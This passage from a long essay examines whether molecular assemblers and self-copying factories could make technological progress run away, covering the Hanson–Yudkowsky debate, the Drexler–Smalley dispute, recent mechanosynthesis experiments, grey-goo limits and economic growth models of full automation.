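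Hanson also doubted that people would want to be self-sufficient. Clemmensen had predicted that anyone with an assembler could drop out of the global economy and live lavishly. Hanson replied in September 1996 that he and Clemmensen could already live as mountain men, with guns and flashlights. He thought this would not be a bad life by historical standards, but few people choose it because they would be poor compared with everyone who stayed.

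A week later, in *One NanoDream, Deconstructed*, Hanson listed what would have to be true for most people to live this way. They would each need an acre, which a population explosion of uploads might prevent. They would also need good free designs, weak enforcement of copyright, and home production nearly as efficient as distant specialised production. Somebody would have to protect their land cheaply, and they would have to prefer living there to living in a city. Hanson had little doubt that such a device would eventually be possible, but he asked how likely it was that all the other conditions would hold. If there were eight independent conditions, each with an 80 percent chance, the chance of all eight would be about 17 percent. The conditions are probably not independent, so this calculation only illustrates how quickly added conditions can make a plausible story unlikely.

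Hanson's explanation based on tribal minds is less persuasive than the economic argument. People may expect self-sufficient factories because of an old bias, but they could still be right. Hanson acknowledged that critics could explain many of his own side's beliefs in the same way.

Hanson reposted parts of the essay during his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Yudkowsky answered that existing factories are a poor guide to how much automation is worth having. A factory that automates one step while people still do the others gains only a little, because it can't run at full speed or close its personnel department until the last worker has gone. And when an operation happens a trillion times, people must automate it, since nobody could use a computer chip if each transistor needed a human supervisor.

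He also thought molecular factories would be easier to automate than ordinary ones. Their designers would specify every part on a very small scale, where things behave regularly, and nobody would be walking around on the factory floor. But he expected full automation to come gradually, as with DNA sequencing, with operators looking after larger and larger systems until, in at least some cases, there was nothing left for them to do.

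Hanson agreed that automation would probably increase step by step, but he did not think automated production had to be local. One group might automate making motors and another making casings, and each could ship its products to the other. Yudkowsky replied that a typical computer did its own work on its own general processor, even though special-purpose chips can do many jobs faster and sending data to them costs almost nothing. He said this example proved nothing, and it has since become weaker, because much of the heaviest computing now takes place on specialised chips in large data centres.

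In *Whither Manufacturing?*, another post from the debate, Hanson explained why large plants are often cheaper. For plants that process bulk materials, output depends roughly on volume, but the cost of building and running them depends more on surface area. A plant with eight times the volume therefore costs only about four times as much, so each tonne costs half as much to process. Small plants, however, save on transport and can offer more variety. Hanson thought the best size would depend on how these and other costs changed, and he warned against confident predictions based on only one or two of them. Yudkowsky did not object to most of this, but suggested that reconfigurable "nanoblocks" could meet many needs on the spot, which would make production more local and design more global.

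Even if Hanson is right about trade, his argument works better against one group racing ahead than against rapid change everywhere. He thought a small group could take over only if it could make all the necessary advances in some very powerful technology by itself, and he knew of no such technology. Most tools, he argued, need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. But the whole community can also speed up. If one firm learns to make motors in half the time, its customers benefit, and some of them may make the machines that the firm uses. Hanson wrote in *Dreams of Autarky* that it was "not crazy" to imagine the whole world economy growing faster than it does now.

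## How much could molecular machines build?

Every fast scenario depends on assemblers that can make many different things. Drexler's leap needs rocket engines and fast computers, Bostrom's uploads need brain scanners and laboratory equipment, and the arms race that worried Phoenix needs weapons. A self-copying machine whose only other product was diamond window panes might ruin the glass industry in a few years, but it would have little effect on progress after that, because cheaper windows don't help anyone design the next machine.

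### From one material to nearly anything

An assembler could be general to very different degrees. Four levels are enough for this question:

1. One material. The machine repeats a few reactions to build up diamond, for example, in whatever shape the customer wants.
2. One family of structures. With a larger set of reactions and a few elements, the machine makes many kinds of part, such as gears, bearings and mechanical computers out of stiff hydrocarbons.
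3. Most manufactured goods. The machine also handles enough metals, semiconductors and plastics to replace most of what factories now make.
4. Nearly anything stable. This is the general assembler, whose products could include foods and drugs.

Hanson's general plants, some of which made little besides mattresses, could sit almost anywhere on this scale.

An assembler limited to one family of structures could still make substitutes for many goods outside that family, because customers seldom care what a product is made of. A bicycle frame of diamond fibre would do the same job as a steel one. Substitution has limits, though. Strong permanent magnets need metals, fertiliser has to contain the elements that crops lack, and food has to be digestible.

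A machine could copy itself without being able to build many other things. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives the chemical formula of an assembler that Merkle and Freitas designed to copy itself in very specialised surroundings. The assembler has about 204 million atoms, and all but 60 of them are carbon or hydrogen. Even billions of these machines, if they worked, could be unable to make a copper wire.

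### What Drexler claimed

Drexler's earliest claim was fairly cautious. In 1981 he wrote that the class of structures mechanosynthesis could produce was "clearly very large", and that one might speculate it included most structures of technological interest. In *Engines of Creation* he made the stronger claim that assemblers would let people build almost anything the laws of nature allow to exist.

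Drexler wrote in a note to *Engines of Creation* that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist". His example was a delicate structure that, like a stone arch, collapses unless all its pieces are already in place. If the design leaves no room for scaffolding, there may be no way to build the structure, even though it would be stable once finished. Critics often attacked the "universal assembler", but according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, that term appears in *Engines of Creation* only in a section heading.

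In his part of *Critique of Nanotechnology* (Garfinkel, 1990), a magazine debate with the journalist Simson Garfinkel, Drexler wrote that assemblers could make almost anything given the right raw materials, fuel, operating conditions and instructions. He expected them to do little of the world's manufacturing directly and instead to build special-purpose production lines to make the products. He also corrected the popular picture of a machine stacking single atoms, explaining that each reaction would add one or several atoms, which the arm would position to within a tenth of a nanometre.

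Garfinkel had shown Drexler's papers to chemists, and one of his main doubts was about how many tools would be needed. Proteins that move molecular fragments usually work with only one or two kinds. A tool with a different shape can't pick the fragment up, or can't let go of it. Drexler answered that an arm could use many specialised tools with a standard handle, and that long sequences of simple operations can produce complicated things, as they do in ordinary factories. Garfinkel thought this only restated the problem, because Drexler had not explained how a limited set of tools would make a wide variety of products.

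Their disagreement matters much less for an assembler that makes a single material than for a general one, because the shortage of tools is a serious objection only to the general one. The same few patterns of bonds recur throughout a diamond, so a handful of tools might be enough to build most of it. A machine for making any drug on request would constantly need to build new arrangements of atoms, and chemists might have to invent a tool for many of them.

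### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecule C₆₀, made the best-known argument against assemblers. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that a chemical reaction involves many atoms at once. When two atoms bond, perhaps a dozen others nearby shift and affect the result. To control the reaction completely, a machine would need a manipulator for each of these atoms. Because the manipulators are also made of atoms, they would be too thick to all fit into a space a nanometre across.

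His other objection was that the fingers would be sticky. An atom that bonds to a manipulator strongly enough to be carried may not come off in the right place. Garfinkel had similarly written in 1990 that an arm could easily pick up a lone atom but might not have the energy to get rid of it. Smalley called both problems fundamental and concluded that self-copying mechanical nanorobots were impossible.

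Drexler, Freitas, Merkle and five others published a rebuttal the same year. They pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes (the machines in cells that make proteins) carry out precise reactions without a finger for every atom. They also cited a 1999 experiment in which Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee used the tip of a microscope to pick up a carbon monoxide molecule and move it to an iron atom on a silver surface, where the molecule came off the tip and bonded to the iron.

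The two men debated directly in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry, but asked what an enzyme-like assembler could make. Enzymes work in water, he wrote, so such a machine could not make steel, silicon crystals or anything else that requires chemistry incompatible with water. He overstated the limits of enzymes, since chemists had known since the 1980s that some also work in organic solvents, although this doesn't enable them to make steel.

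Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together in a dry, controlled space, and the molecules' positions would determine which reaction took place. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, but usually not the intended one, which requires the atoms to follow a particular path through many dimensions of possible movement.

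Smalley's argument is persuasive against a machine that must force any atom into any position. Drexler needed only a set of reactions in which the surrounding atoms settle into the right places on their own. Chemists could find enough of these reactions to build one family of structures but not most other materials. Neither Smalley nor Drexler could show from theory alone how many such reactions exist.

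### Heat and sticky surfaces

Richard Jones, a British physicist who wrote *Soft Machines* (2004), was more worried about how whole machines would behave. At room temperature, the atoms in a small machine vibrate, and any surrounding water molecules hit it from all sides. Surfaces that come close together tend to stick, which matters a great deal for a part that is nearly all surface. Jones argued that cells use these effects, since random motion brings their molecules together and stickiness makes the right ones assemble. An engineer who copies gears and shafts from large machines has to fight the same effects constantly.

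Drexler had answered part of this in 1990. Everything vibrates and bends, he wrote, and machines work regardless, though heat becomes a crucial design problem at this scale. The standard formula for how far an arm's tip strays is

*x* = √(*k*_B*T*/*k*)

where *x* is the typical sideways movement, *T* is the absolute temperature, *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant and *k* is the stiffness of the arm. An arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre strays about 0.02 nanometres at room temperature, much less than the 0.15 nanometres between bonded carbon atoms in diamond. A floppy arm with a hundredth of that stiffness strays 0.2 nanometres and would often miss its target altogether.

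The error rate depends very strongly on stiffness. Suppose the wrong reaction happens whenever the tip is more than 0.08 nanometres off to either side. The arm with a stiffness of 10 makes about one such error in 12,000 operations. An arm four times as stiff strays half as far and makes about four errors in 10¹⁵, close to the one in 10¹⁵ that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* cites from Drexler's calculations for a stiff hydrocarbon arm. But if the stiffer arm were half as stiff as its designers thought, errors would be several million times more common.

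Cooling also helps. Jones (2008) remarked in a blog post, *Coming soon (or not)*, that liquid nitrogen reduces thermal vibration only by about a factor of two. In the example above, that improves accuracy as much as making the arm four times stiffer.

Jones did not think this ruled out all assemblers. In the discussion, he objected that the mechanical approach doesn't suit the "warm wet world", particularly the inside of the body. Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist writer, replied that nobody planned to put assemblers there, and that factories elsewhere would build tougher devices for medical use. Jones answered that these devices would still use the same mechanical methods to get power, sense their surroundings and process information.

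Jones and Anissimov also disagreed about whether such machines would be worth the money. Jones had written that machines that worked only in a vacuum and at low temperatures would have almost no economic importance. Anissimov thought a machine that could mass-produce solar cells and factories with hardly any labour would pay for itself even if it needed liquid helium. Anissimov seems right in principle, because the products could leave the vacuum once finished. But the industrial processes Jones knew of that needed an ultra-high vacuum or liquid helium were all painfully expensive, and he could not immediately think of one that needed both. These costs would affect any assembler that works under such conditions, however narrow its range, and would make a factory in every home particularly unlikely.

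### What calculation could establish

The US Congress asked whether manufacturing of this kind was feasible, and the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, responded in its 2006 report *A Matter of Size*. The council concluded that people could calculate how such systems might perform, but could not reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speeds or energy efficiency they would eventually achieve. It also could not predict with confidence how complex or perfect the products would be, or which line of research would lead to such systems. It did not find that assemblers were impossible, and it recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations and link them to the theory.

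If the range of reactions can't be predicted, nobody can be confident that Drexler's general assembler is possible or that the range is as small as his critics claim.

In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle argued that engineers should design assemblers before anyone could build them. They wrote that people can't judge how hard an assembler is to build until they have at least one worked design. Critics would then find the impossible parts and the designers would replace them. Their example was the programmable computer. Babbage had planned one by 1834, and the electrical relays for a much easier version were common by the 1850s, but nobody built such a machine until 1941. They thought a more thorough search for designs could have saved almost a century.

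The example shows that neglect can delay a workable machine, but it is less helpful in deciding whether a particular design is workable. Telegraph engineers in the 1850s had seen thousands of relays open and close, whereas most of the reactions in an assembler design had only been simulated.

An argument in the 1990 debate shows how hard it was to settle such questions without experiments. Rick Danheiser, a chemist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected that one of Drexler's computer parts contained a ring of atoms like the one in cyclobutadiene, a molecule that begins reacting with other molecules of its kind at 25 degrees above absolute zero. Drexler replied that in a machine the ring would never meet another one, and reported that Danheiser agreed when Drexler telephoned him. Garfinkel still complained that if he proved a structure unstable, Drexler could simply propose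 a different one.

### What cells show

Cells show that molecular machines can build precisely and copy themselves. A bacterial ribosome joins up to about twenty amino acids a second and makes a mistake roughly once in several thousand. The enzymes that copy a bacterium's DNA work at up to about a thousand units a second. After other enzymes have checked and repaired the copy, it contains at most about one error per billion units. Much of this accuracy comes from finding and correcting mistakes, so an artificial assembler might not need to get every step right either.

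But cells build from a narrow range of materials. The ribosome forms only peptide bonds and nearly always uses the same twenty amino acids. Some organisms do make hard things. Diatoms, which are single-celled algae, grow shells of glass, and certain bacteria grow tiny magnets. They control where the minerals form but don't place each atom.

Biology is therefore excellent evidence for an assembler limited to one family of structures, which for most of history supplied people's food, clothing, fuel and much of their housing. Biology is only weak evidence for an assembler that can make nearly anything. Living things never faced selection pressure to make most materials, so the absence of those materials from biology doesn't show that molecular machines couldn't make them.

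### What laboratories have built

In *Engines of Creation at 40*, Ventura (2026) still described the molecular nanofactory as a long-term goal, but laboratories have begun to test some of the reactions Drexler and Smalley argued about.

Physicists learned to slide atoms across a surface long before they could stack them. In 1990 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer spelled "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms, and in 2016 a Dutch group stored about 8,000 bits by moving gaps in a layer of chlorine atoms. Software can now do much of this work. In *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States*, Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues (2025) trained a program to choose the voltage, current and speed for dragging carbon monoxide molecules across copper. It arranged 37 of them in a triangular lattice, though a person had to repair the microscope's tip when its shape changed.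 This method can't build upwards because the tip only slides the molecules across the copper.

Picking an atom up and putting it down elsewhere is harder, because contact with the surface tends to change the tip. Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham first tried to work on diamond, which is central to many assembler designs. They got only a few poor images and switched to silicon after about a year. Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues (2026), in *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber*, review the Nottingham work and report placing five copper atoms one after another from a copper-coated tip. They stress that such a run is the exception, because a clump of atoms usually comes off before long, although other groups have managed hundreds of more consistent transfers. The Nottingham group also built a compact cluster of three atoms by lowering them from above, which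 they could not do by sliding, and they have tentative evidence of a fourth atom sitting out of the plane.

The most relevant results come from CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle. The researchers scatter many identical molecules on a silicon wafer and lower a flat-topped silicon chip over them. In this inverted microscope, the molecules replace the usual single metal tip, whose exact shape nobody knows. Each molecule stands on three legs and carries a pair of carbon atoms. It both images the chip and can bond its carbon to a chosen spot there. After each transfer, the researchers move the chip to a fresh molecule.

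Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used this method to build two four-atom carbon chains side by side, in four steps:

| Step | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair on the silicon | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place another pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Add a pair to one of them, making a chain of four | 45 of 49 | 92% |
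| Do the same to the other | 27 of 32 | 84% |

At these rates, an attempt at all four steps would succeed about 70 percent of the time. The team's largest pattern is an X made of nine carbon pairs, or 18 atoms. They worked in an ultra-high vacuum at four degrees above absolute zero, where the pairs stayed in place for days to weeks.

These experiments also show how Smalley's sticky fingers problem works in practice. The carbon starts out bonded to a germanium atom on the tool, then also bonds to a silicon atom on the chip. When the tool pulls away, one of the two bonds has to break. In the experiments, the carbon nearly always stayed on the chip, even though Cowie and colleagues calculated that its bond to the tool was slightly stronger, at 5.20 electronvolts compared with 5.14 for the bond to the chip.

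On bare silicon, the same tool was much less reliable. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that it left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts, or 54 percent. In many of the others, it pulled a silicon atom out of the chip. The researchers then shortened the tool's legs and replaced its germanium atom with carbon, which strengthened the bond to about 5.49 electronvolts. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, including 100 at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Smalley was right that molecular tools stick to the atoms they handle, but chemists can choose how strongly, and a tool that doesn't release its atom is useful for removing material.

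His point about neighbouring atoms also has some support. The Nottingham group used a tip to flip pairs of silicon atoms from one tilt to the other. In hundreds of attempts starting from the surface's natural pattern, Alonso Perez and colleagues never managed to flip a pair without disturbing one next to it. When Blue and colleagues removed two silicon atoms from neighbouring rows, the atoms left behind spontaneously formed a new pair. Jones had warned that surfaces might rearrange this way and spoil the shapes of small machine parts.

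CBN dealt with the fat fingers problem by preparing the site instead of holding every atom. For the 93 percent result, the researchers started with silicon covered in hydrogen and removed two hydrogen atoms where they wanted the carbon to go, which left the carbon few other places to bond. This seems a good general method, but somebody has to work out a suitable tool and preparation for each new reaction. Fat and sticky fingers therefore no longer seem to be objections to every assembler, though they are still good reasons to doubt a general one.

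These experiments are still enormously far from an assembler. Drexler allowed a billion atoms for his self-copying machine. Adding them two at a time would take 500 million operations. To have an even chance of making no mistake, the machine could fail only about once in 700 million operations. CBN's four steps failed about once in 15. Even 163 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 2 percent. Error correction would make the target much easier to reach, and Blue and colleagues have made a start by removing a stray silicon atom that an earlier step had left on the surface.

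The process is also slow. The researchers bring the chip and tool together, draw them apart and take an image, then repeat this, moving 50 trillionths of a metre closer each time, until something changes. If each transfer took one minute, 500 million transfers would take about 950 years. Drexler's assembler is supposed to do the same work in 1,000 seconds. Automation and many tools working at once could close much of that gap, but nobody has yet built the machine that would operate them.

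Other researchers build with DNA. Since 2006, they have been able to fold long strands of it into almost any small shape. In 2010, Nadrian Seeman's group made a DNA assembly line on which a molecular walker collected gold particles from up to three stations, giving eight possible products. In 2018, a German group reported a DNA arm that an electric field could swing in milliseconds. These machines can carry other molecules to chosen places, but DNA is flexible and the parts are large, so they position things much less precisely than a chemical bond requires.

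Designed proteins come closer to doing chemistry. With the help of AI tools, David Baker's group at the University of Washington has designed proteins that fit together like an axle and a rotor. In 2025 it reported enzymes designed from scratch that break a particular kind of chemical bond in several steps. Bacteria can make such proteins by the kilogram at room temperature, a great advantage over methods that need liquid helium. But each enzyme does one job, and the products are still mostly molecules that enzymes can handle.

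### How generality affects speed

An assembler that could make only one material would probably cause a single jump in some industries, which could be large without making later change faster. Very cheap diamond would improve cutting tools, windows, electronics and anything that has to be light and strong. Engineers would spend years redesigning products to take advantage of it, as they did with aluminium and plastics.

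If an assembler could build only one family of structures, its effects would depend on the family. Designed proteins could transform medicine and the chemical industry, but they are poor materials for a fast computer. Stiff hydrocarbons might supply computers, motors, structural parts and the assemblers themselves. People could then expand their factories and computing power together, which is most of what Bostrom's argument requires, even if they still had to buy magnets and food made by other means. An assembler could therefore be dangerous or revolutionary long before it was general-purpose.

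If an assembler could make most manufactured goods, it could produce the sudden flood of products that Drexler and Phoenix expected from stored designs. After that, the pace of change would depend on how quickly people produced new designs.

A machine that could make nearly any stable structure would add some important products, such as drugs on request. It would also let engineers use a new material as soon as they thought of it. With a narrower machine, they would often have to do chemistry first. If a new product needs ten unfamiliar reactions, and a laboratory takes six months to make each one reliable, the product will take five years of laboratory work even if the factory can then make it in an afternoon. Ten laboratories working at once could cut that to six months, but a faster factory would not shorten the research.

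## Would machines that copy themselves make progress run away?

Suppose chemists find all the reactions they need, and somebody builds a factory that can copy itself in a week. The two factories make two more the following week, and so on. This is exponential growth with a constant doubling time of one week. Runaway change requires a doubling time that keeps shrinking, so copying alone, however fast, does not produce it.

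According to Open Philanthropy, the world economy has on average doubled faster as it has grown over the centuries. The number of self-copying factories would not double faster and faster unless something also kept improving the factories.

### A year of weekly doublings

Exponential growth would still produce enormous quantities quickly. A one-kilogram factory that doubled in mass every week would weigh 4.5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms after 52 weeks. That is nearly the mass of all living things on Earth, which *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000) puts at about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. If the factory kept doubling, it would outweigh the planet in week 83.

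A shortage of energy would stop it well before then. Freitas used Drexler's figure of about 100 megajoules to build a kilogram of product without much effort to save energy. At that rate, each kilogram of factory needs 165 watts to copy itself in a week, which is easy to supply for the first few months. After 37 weeks, the factory would need slightly more power than humanity uses now. After 50 weeks, it would need more than the Earth absorbs from sunlight.

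That sunlight amounts to about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, roughly 6,000 times present human energy use. Thirteen doublings would take human energy use past that limit. This would take nearly two centuries at one doubling every fifteen years, but only three months at one doubling a week.

The practical limit comes sooner because most sunlight falls on the sea. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* (Binder, 2026), part of a study of how fast an automated economy could grow, describes a very lightweight solar power system. Covering all the land with it would supply about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, some 330 times present power use, or only a little over eight doublings.

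Factories could use nuclear power instead, but then waste heat becomes a problem. Solar panels mostly use energy that would have warmed the Earth anyway, whereas a reactor adds heat. In a simple calculation that ignores greenhouse gases, the Earth's surface settles at the temperature where it radiates heat as fast as it receives it:

*P* = 4π*R*²*εσT*⁴

Here *P* is the total power in watts, *R* is the Earth's radius, *ε* is how well the surface radiates (1 is perfect), *σ* is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. With the values Freitas used, an extra 2.5 × 10¹⁵ watts warms the surface by about one degree. That is roughly 130 times present human energy use, which would have to double about seven times to reach it.

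Materials could also run short. A factory of 10¹⁵ kilograms made mostly of carbon would need more carbon than the whole atmosphere contains, though there is much more in coal and carbonate rock. Shortages of rarer elements would come sooner. Binder found that the solar design would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium at about 100 terawatts, less than three doublings from today's 18 terawatts, and reserves of tin at about 1,000 terawatts. People could extract iodine from seawater and probably design panels without caesium, but the factories may have to wait for someone to do that design work.

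These limits restrict how far growth can go more than how fast it can start. An industry that expanded a few hundredfold in two months would greatly change the world before it ran out of land. Knowledge can also keep increasing after the mass of machinery has stopped growing, since a better design may do more with the same energy.

### Replicators that escape

The best-known fear about self-copying machines is that some would escape and turn Earth's plants and animals into more machines. This disaster, popularly called "grey goo" and termed global ecophagy by Freitas, would involve no technological progress. Freitas considered a replicator of 70 million atoms that copies itself in about 100 seconds. If food, energy and travel posed no difficulty, its descendants could consume all life on Earth in about two hours.

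Waste heat makes this much slower. A swarm that must keep the Earth's average temperature at or below 27 degrees Celsius reaches that limit within a few hours, after consuming only 0.001 percent of the biosphere. From then on it cannot increase its power use, so it adds the same mass each day, and each doubling takes about twice as long as the one before. According to Freitas, the last 17 doublings take about seven months. A swarm that warmed the Earth by only 4 degrees, which he thought was near the threshold for immediate detection, would need about 20 months.

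Scarce elements would slow it further. Existing designs for diamond-like machine parts contain far more sulphur than living things or ordinary rocks do, and Freitas estimated that gathering enough of it could make copying take up to 41 times as long. He concluded that careful monitoring would detect every kind of ecophagy he examined early enough for people to respond. This is reassuring if people have already built defences, but seven months would be a very short time to invent them.

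Phoenix and Drexler argued in 2004 that molecular manufacturing does not need free-living replicators, since factories fixed to a bench can copy themselves too. A machine that could forage in the wild would be much harder to design and no more useful to a manufacturer, so they thought people would build one only deliberately. They worried more about people using molecular manufacturing to do harm.

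### If machines can do all the work

Economists have a simple model for an economy in which machines can do everything, including building more machines:

*Y* = *AK*

*Y* is output per year, *K* is the stock of machines and *A* is how much each unit of machinery produces in a year. People reinvest a share *s* of the output, and a share *δ* of the machines wears out each year. The stock therefore gains *sAK* and loses *δK*, so its growth rate is

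*sA* − *δ*

Suppose machines produce a third of their own value each year and 5 percent of them wear out. If people reinvest a fifth of output, the economy grows by 1.7 percent a year. If they reinvest four-fifths, it grows by about 22 percent and doubles in just over three years. Now suppose the machines are nanofactories that produce their own value every week, so that *A* is about 52. Reinvesting a fifth of output then doubles the economy in less than a month.

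The growth rate of an *AK* economy does not depend on the economy's size, *K*, so a large one doubles no faster than a small one. Such an economy can grow very fast for as long as resources last without running away in the sense used here.

Things go very differently if people remain necessary. A standard model for that case is

*Y* = *K*ᵃ*L*¹⁻ᵃ

where *L* is the amount of human labour and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly output responds to machines. With *a* = 0.4, a thousandfold increase in machines raises output by a factor of 1,000⁰·⁴, or about sixteen. Each machine then produces only a sixty-third as much as before, because a thousand times as many machines share the same workers. Every machine still wears out, so eventually all the reinvestment goes into replacing old ones, and growth stops.

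A nanofactory that copies itself looks like the *AK* economy, but that model requires machines to do every job that production depends on. If people still have to prospect for minerals, install equipment and design products, a world full of nanofactories is closer to the second model, at least once the nanofactories have met the demand for existing designs.

Hanson accepted that the first model could produce very fast growth. Treder (2005), in *Next Big Thing*, quotes him as saying that about 70 percent of world income pays for human labour, and that slow population growth has limited economic growth. Once machines could do almost everything people do, simple models would allow the economy to double in "a month, a week, or even less". He was therefore much less sceptical about machines that replace workers than about machines that replace only factories.

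Later work agrees that replacing workers is important. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models of an economy in which AI can do essentially all work. In these models, automating production so that machines can reproduce themselves dramatically raises the growth rate even if nobody automates research, while automating research alone might not. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that growth can become at least ten times faster only if automation is complete, because otherwise the tasks that people still do limit growth.

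Economists call such tasks weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimated that in the United States machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines, but the remaining human tasks still slow growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concluded that growth speeds up only when machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

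Sources disagree about how much weak links limit growth. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, reports that growth rises to 13 percent by 2040 in the fastest of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios, but expects at least 30 percent because automation will come sooner. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also thought weak links were a limited obstacle. If people must still do one task in twenty, everyone who used to do the other nineteen can move to that one, so production can grow twentyfold before it needs more workers.

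That is a good answer if almost anyone can learn the remaining task, but it is less convincing for assemblers, because the remaining task would be design. A former warehouse worker might become a competent installer of nanofactories in a month, but few people could learn to design a machine that repairs cells.

### How fast industry could copy itself

In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, Binder (2026) tried to estimate how fast an automated economy could expand using existing machines. The estimate began with US government data on purchases among about 400 industries in 2017, along with figures for their equipment and how fast it wears out. John von Neumann had shown how to calculate the fastest rate at which such a set of industries could reproduce itself if all its output went into expansion.

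Binder assumed that AI could do all human work, using robots for physical tasks, and that production methods did not otherwise improve. Under these assumptions, the economy would double in about a year. Poorer ores would make little difference, and construction delays would still leave the doubling time well under two years. The need for robots and computers does not slow growth much because they are cheap compared with the labour they replace. A $30,000 robot working around the clock could pay for itself in six weeks.

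Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought had reached a similar figure in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expected growth to start with AI directing human workers, which could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Fully automated robot factories could then copy themselves about once a year with current technology. They also expected this doubling time to fall as manufacturers gained experience, and thought nanotechnology might eventually bring it down to days or weeks. They based the estimate of days or weeks on past improvements in manufacturing and on how fast living things reproduce, so it is much more speculative than the estimate of one year.

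Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, let the automated economy choose better among known methods, including older ones from American records that go back to 1947. This cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. The final part of the series considers new technology and asks how quickly an energy system could pay back the energy used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and supplies 10 megajoules a day, it needs ten days to pay for another panel. An economy that runs on such panels cannot double in less than about seven days, even if everything else is free. (The limit is shorter than ten days because the new panels start contributing before the ten days are up.)

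Present solar power needs more than a year to pay back its energy when one counts everything that goes into it. Binder designed a replacement that would last only a year, a thin plastic film unrolled on the ground and held down with staples. With batteries and a thousand kilometres of power lines, it would pay back its energy in about ten days. The results of the series look like this:

| Production methods | Doubling time |
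|---|---|
| American methods of 2017, all output reinvested | about a year |
| The same methods, half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| The best choice of known methods | 4 to 8 months |
| Thin solar panels, counting the factories that make them | no less than 10 days to a month |
| Nanotechnology that does all its work locally | possibly several days |

The last two rows are limits set by energy supply, and other industries might well be slower. Nanotechnology that had to store electricity overnight and send it across the country would fall in the same range as the thin panels, because the same physics would apply to its batteries and cables.

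At Drexler's figure of 100 megajoules a kilogram, a factory that copies itself in his 1,000 seconds needs 100 kilowatts for each kilogram of its mass. A one-kilogram factory could run on a good industrial power supply. After ten doublings, less than three hours later, it would weigh a tonne and need about 100 megawatts, the output of a small power station. From then on, it would have to work mostly on building power plants. One square metre of Binder's panel weighs about 100 grams and delivers 40 watts on average, so it would take nearly three days to generate the energy used to make it. The factory's doubling time would therefore rise from 1,000 seconds to at least two days.

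Automated industry would also start slowly. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* (Binder, 2026) treats it as a small sector growing inside a large ordinary economy. More outside investment makes the automated sector take over sooner but does not change its final growth rate. Total production would take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation, for example, would double in about four years and again in about two more.

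A shrinking doubling time is therefore weaker evidence of runaway change than it seems. Suppose the ordinary economy produces 100 units a year and never grows, while an automated sector starts at 1 unit and doubles every year. Total output takes 6.7 years to double, then 1.6 years, then 1.2, then 1.1. Later doublings will never take less than a year, though someone extrapolating from the earlier ones might expect them to take weeks. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives a real example of extrapolation going wrong. A 1960 model predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if the growth of the time continued.

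In the comments on Binder's first post, one reader suspected that computer chips would be the bottleneck, because chip production is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips were a small part of the equipment needed and that manufacturers could make up for long delays by starting more plants, but admitted not having studied the question in detail. If the reader is right, an assembler that could make computers would be especially valuable. Another reader asked who would buy a car every other day. Someone answered that countries could always spend more on an arms race, which is true but makes rapid growth sound much less attractive.

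These estimates suggest that industry could grow extremely fast without assemblers or superhuman intelligence. Most of the speed comes from machines that can do people's work, which assemblers alone do not provide. Assemblers might shorten the doubling time, perhaps from months to days or weeks.

### A jump or a higher growth rate

In his 1998 comment on Vinge's essay, Hanson discussed faster and smarter minds and distinguished a one-time gain in output from faster growth. If people can suddenly do certain calculations more quickly, those calculations become cheaper and world output jumps, but output need not grow any faster afterwards.

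The same reasoning applies to assemblers. If they make manufacturing almost free, people get the saving only once, because there is almost no cost left to cut. The calculation based on manufacturing's share of the economy, for instance, gave a one-time gain of 18 percent.

An improvement could cause a one-time rise in output or permanently faster growth, depending on which model is right. Suppose an invention makes every machine twice as productive. In the economy that still needs human labour, with *a* = 0.4, output doubles at once, then climbs to about 3.2 times its old level as people use some of the extra income to build more machines, and stops there. In the *AK* economy, the invention doubles *A*, which is part of the growth rate. Growth before subtracting wear and tear therefore rises permanently from, say, 40 percent a year to 80 percent. Hanson's objection is thus strong only while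 production still needs people.

Even in the *AK* economy, one invention raises the growth rate only once. Runaway change requires economic growth to keep raising *A*. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) shows that if *A* equals *Y*^ω, where ω is any number above zero, output *Y* becomes infinite in a finite time.

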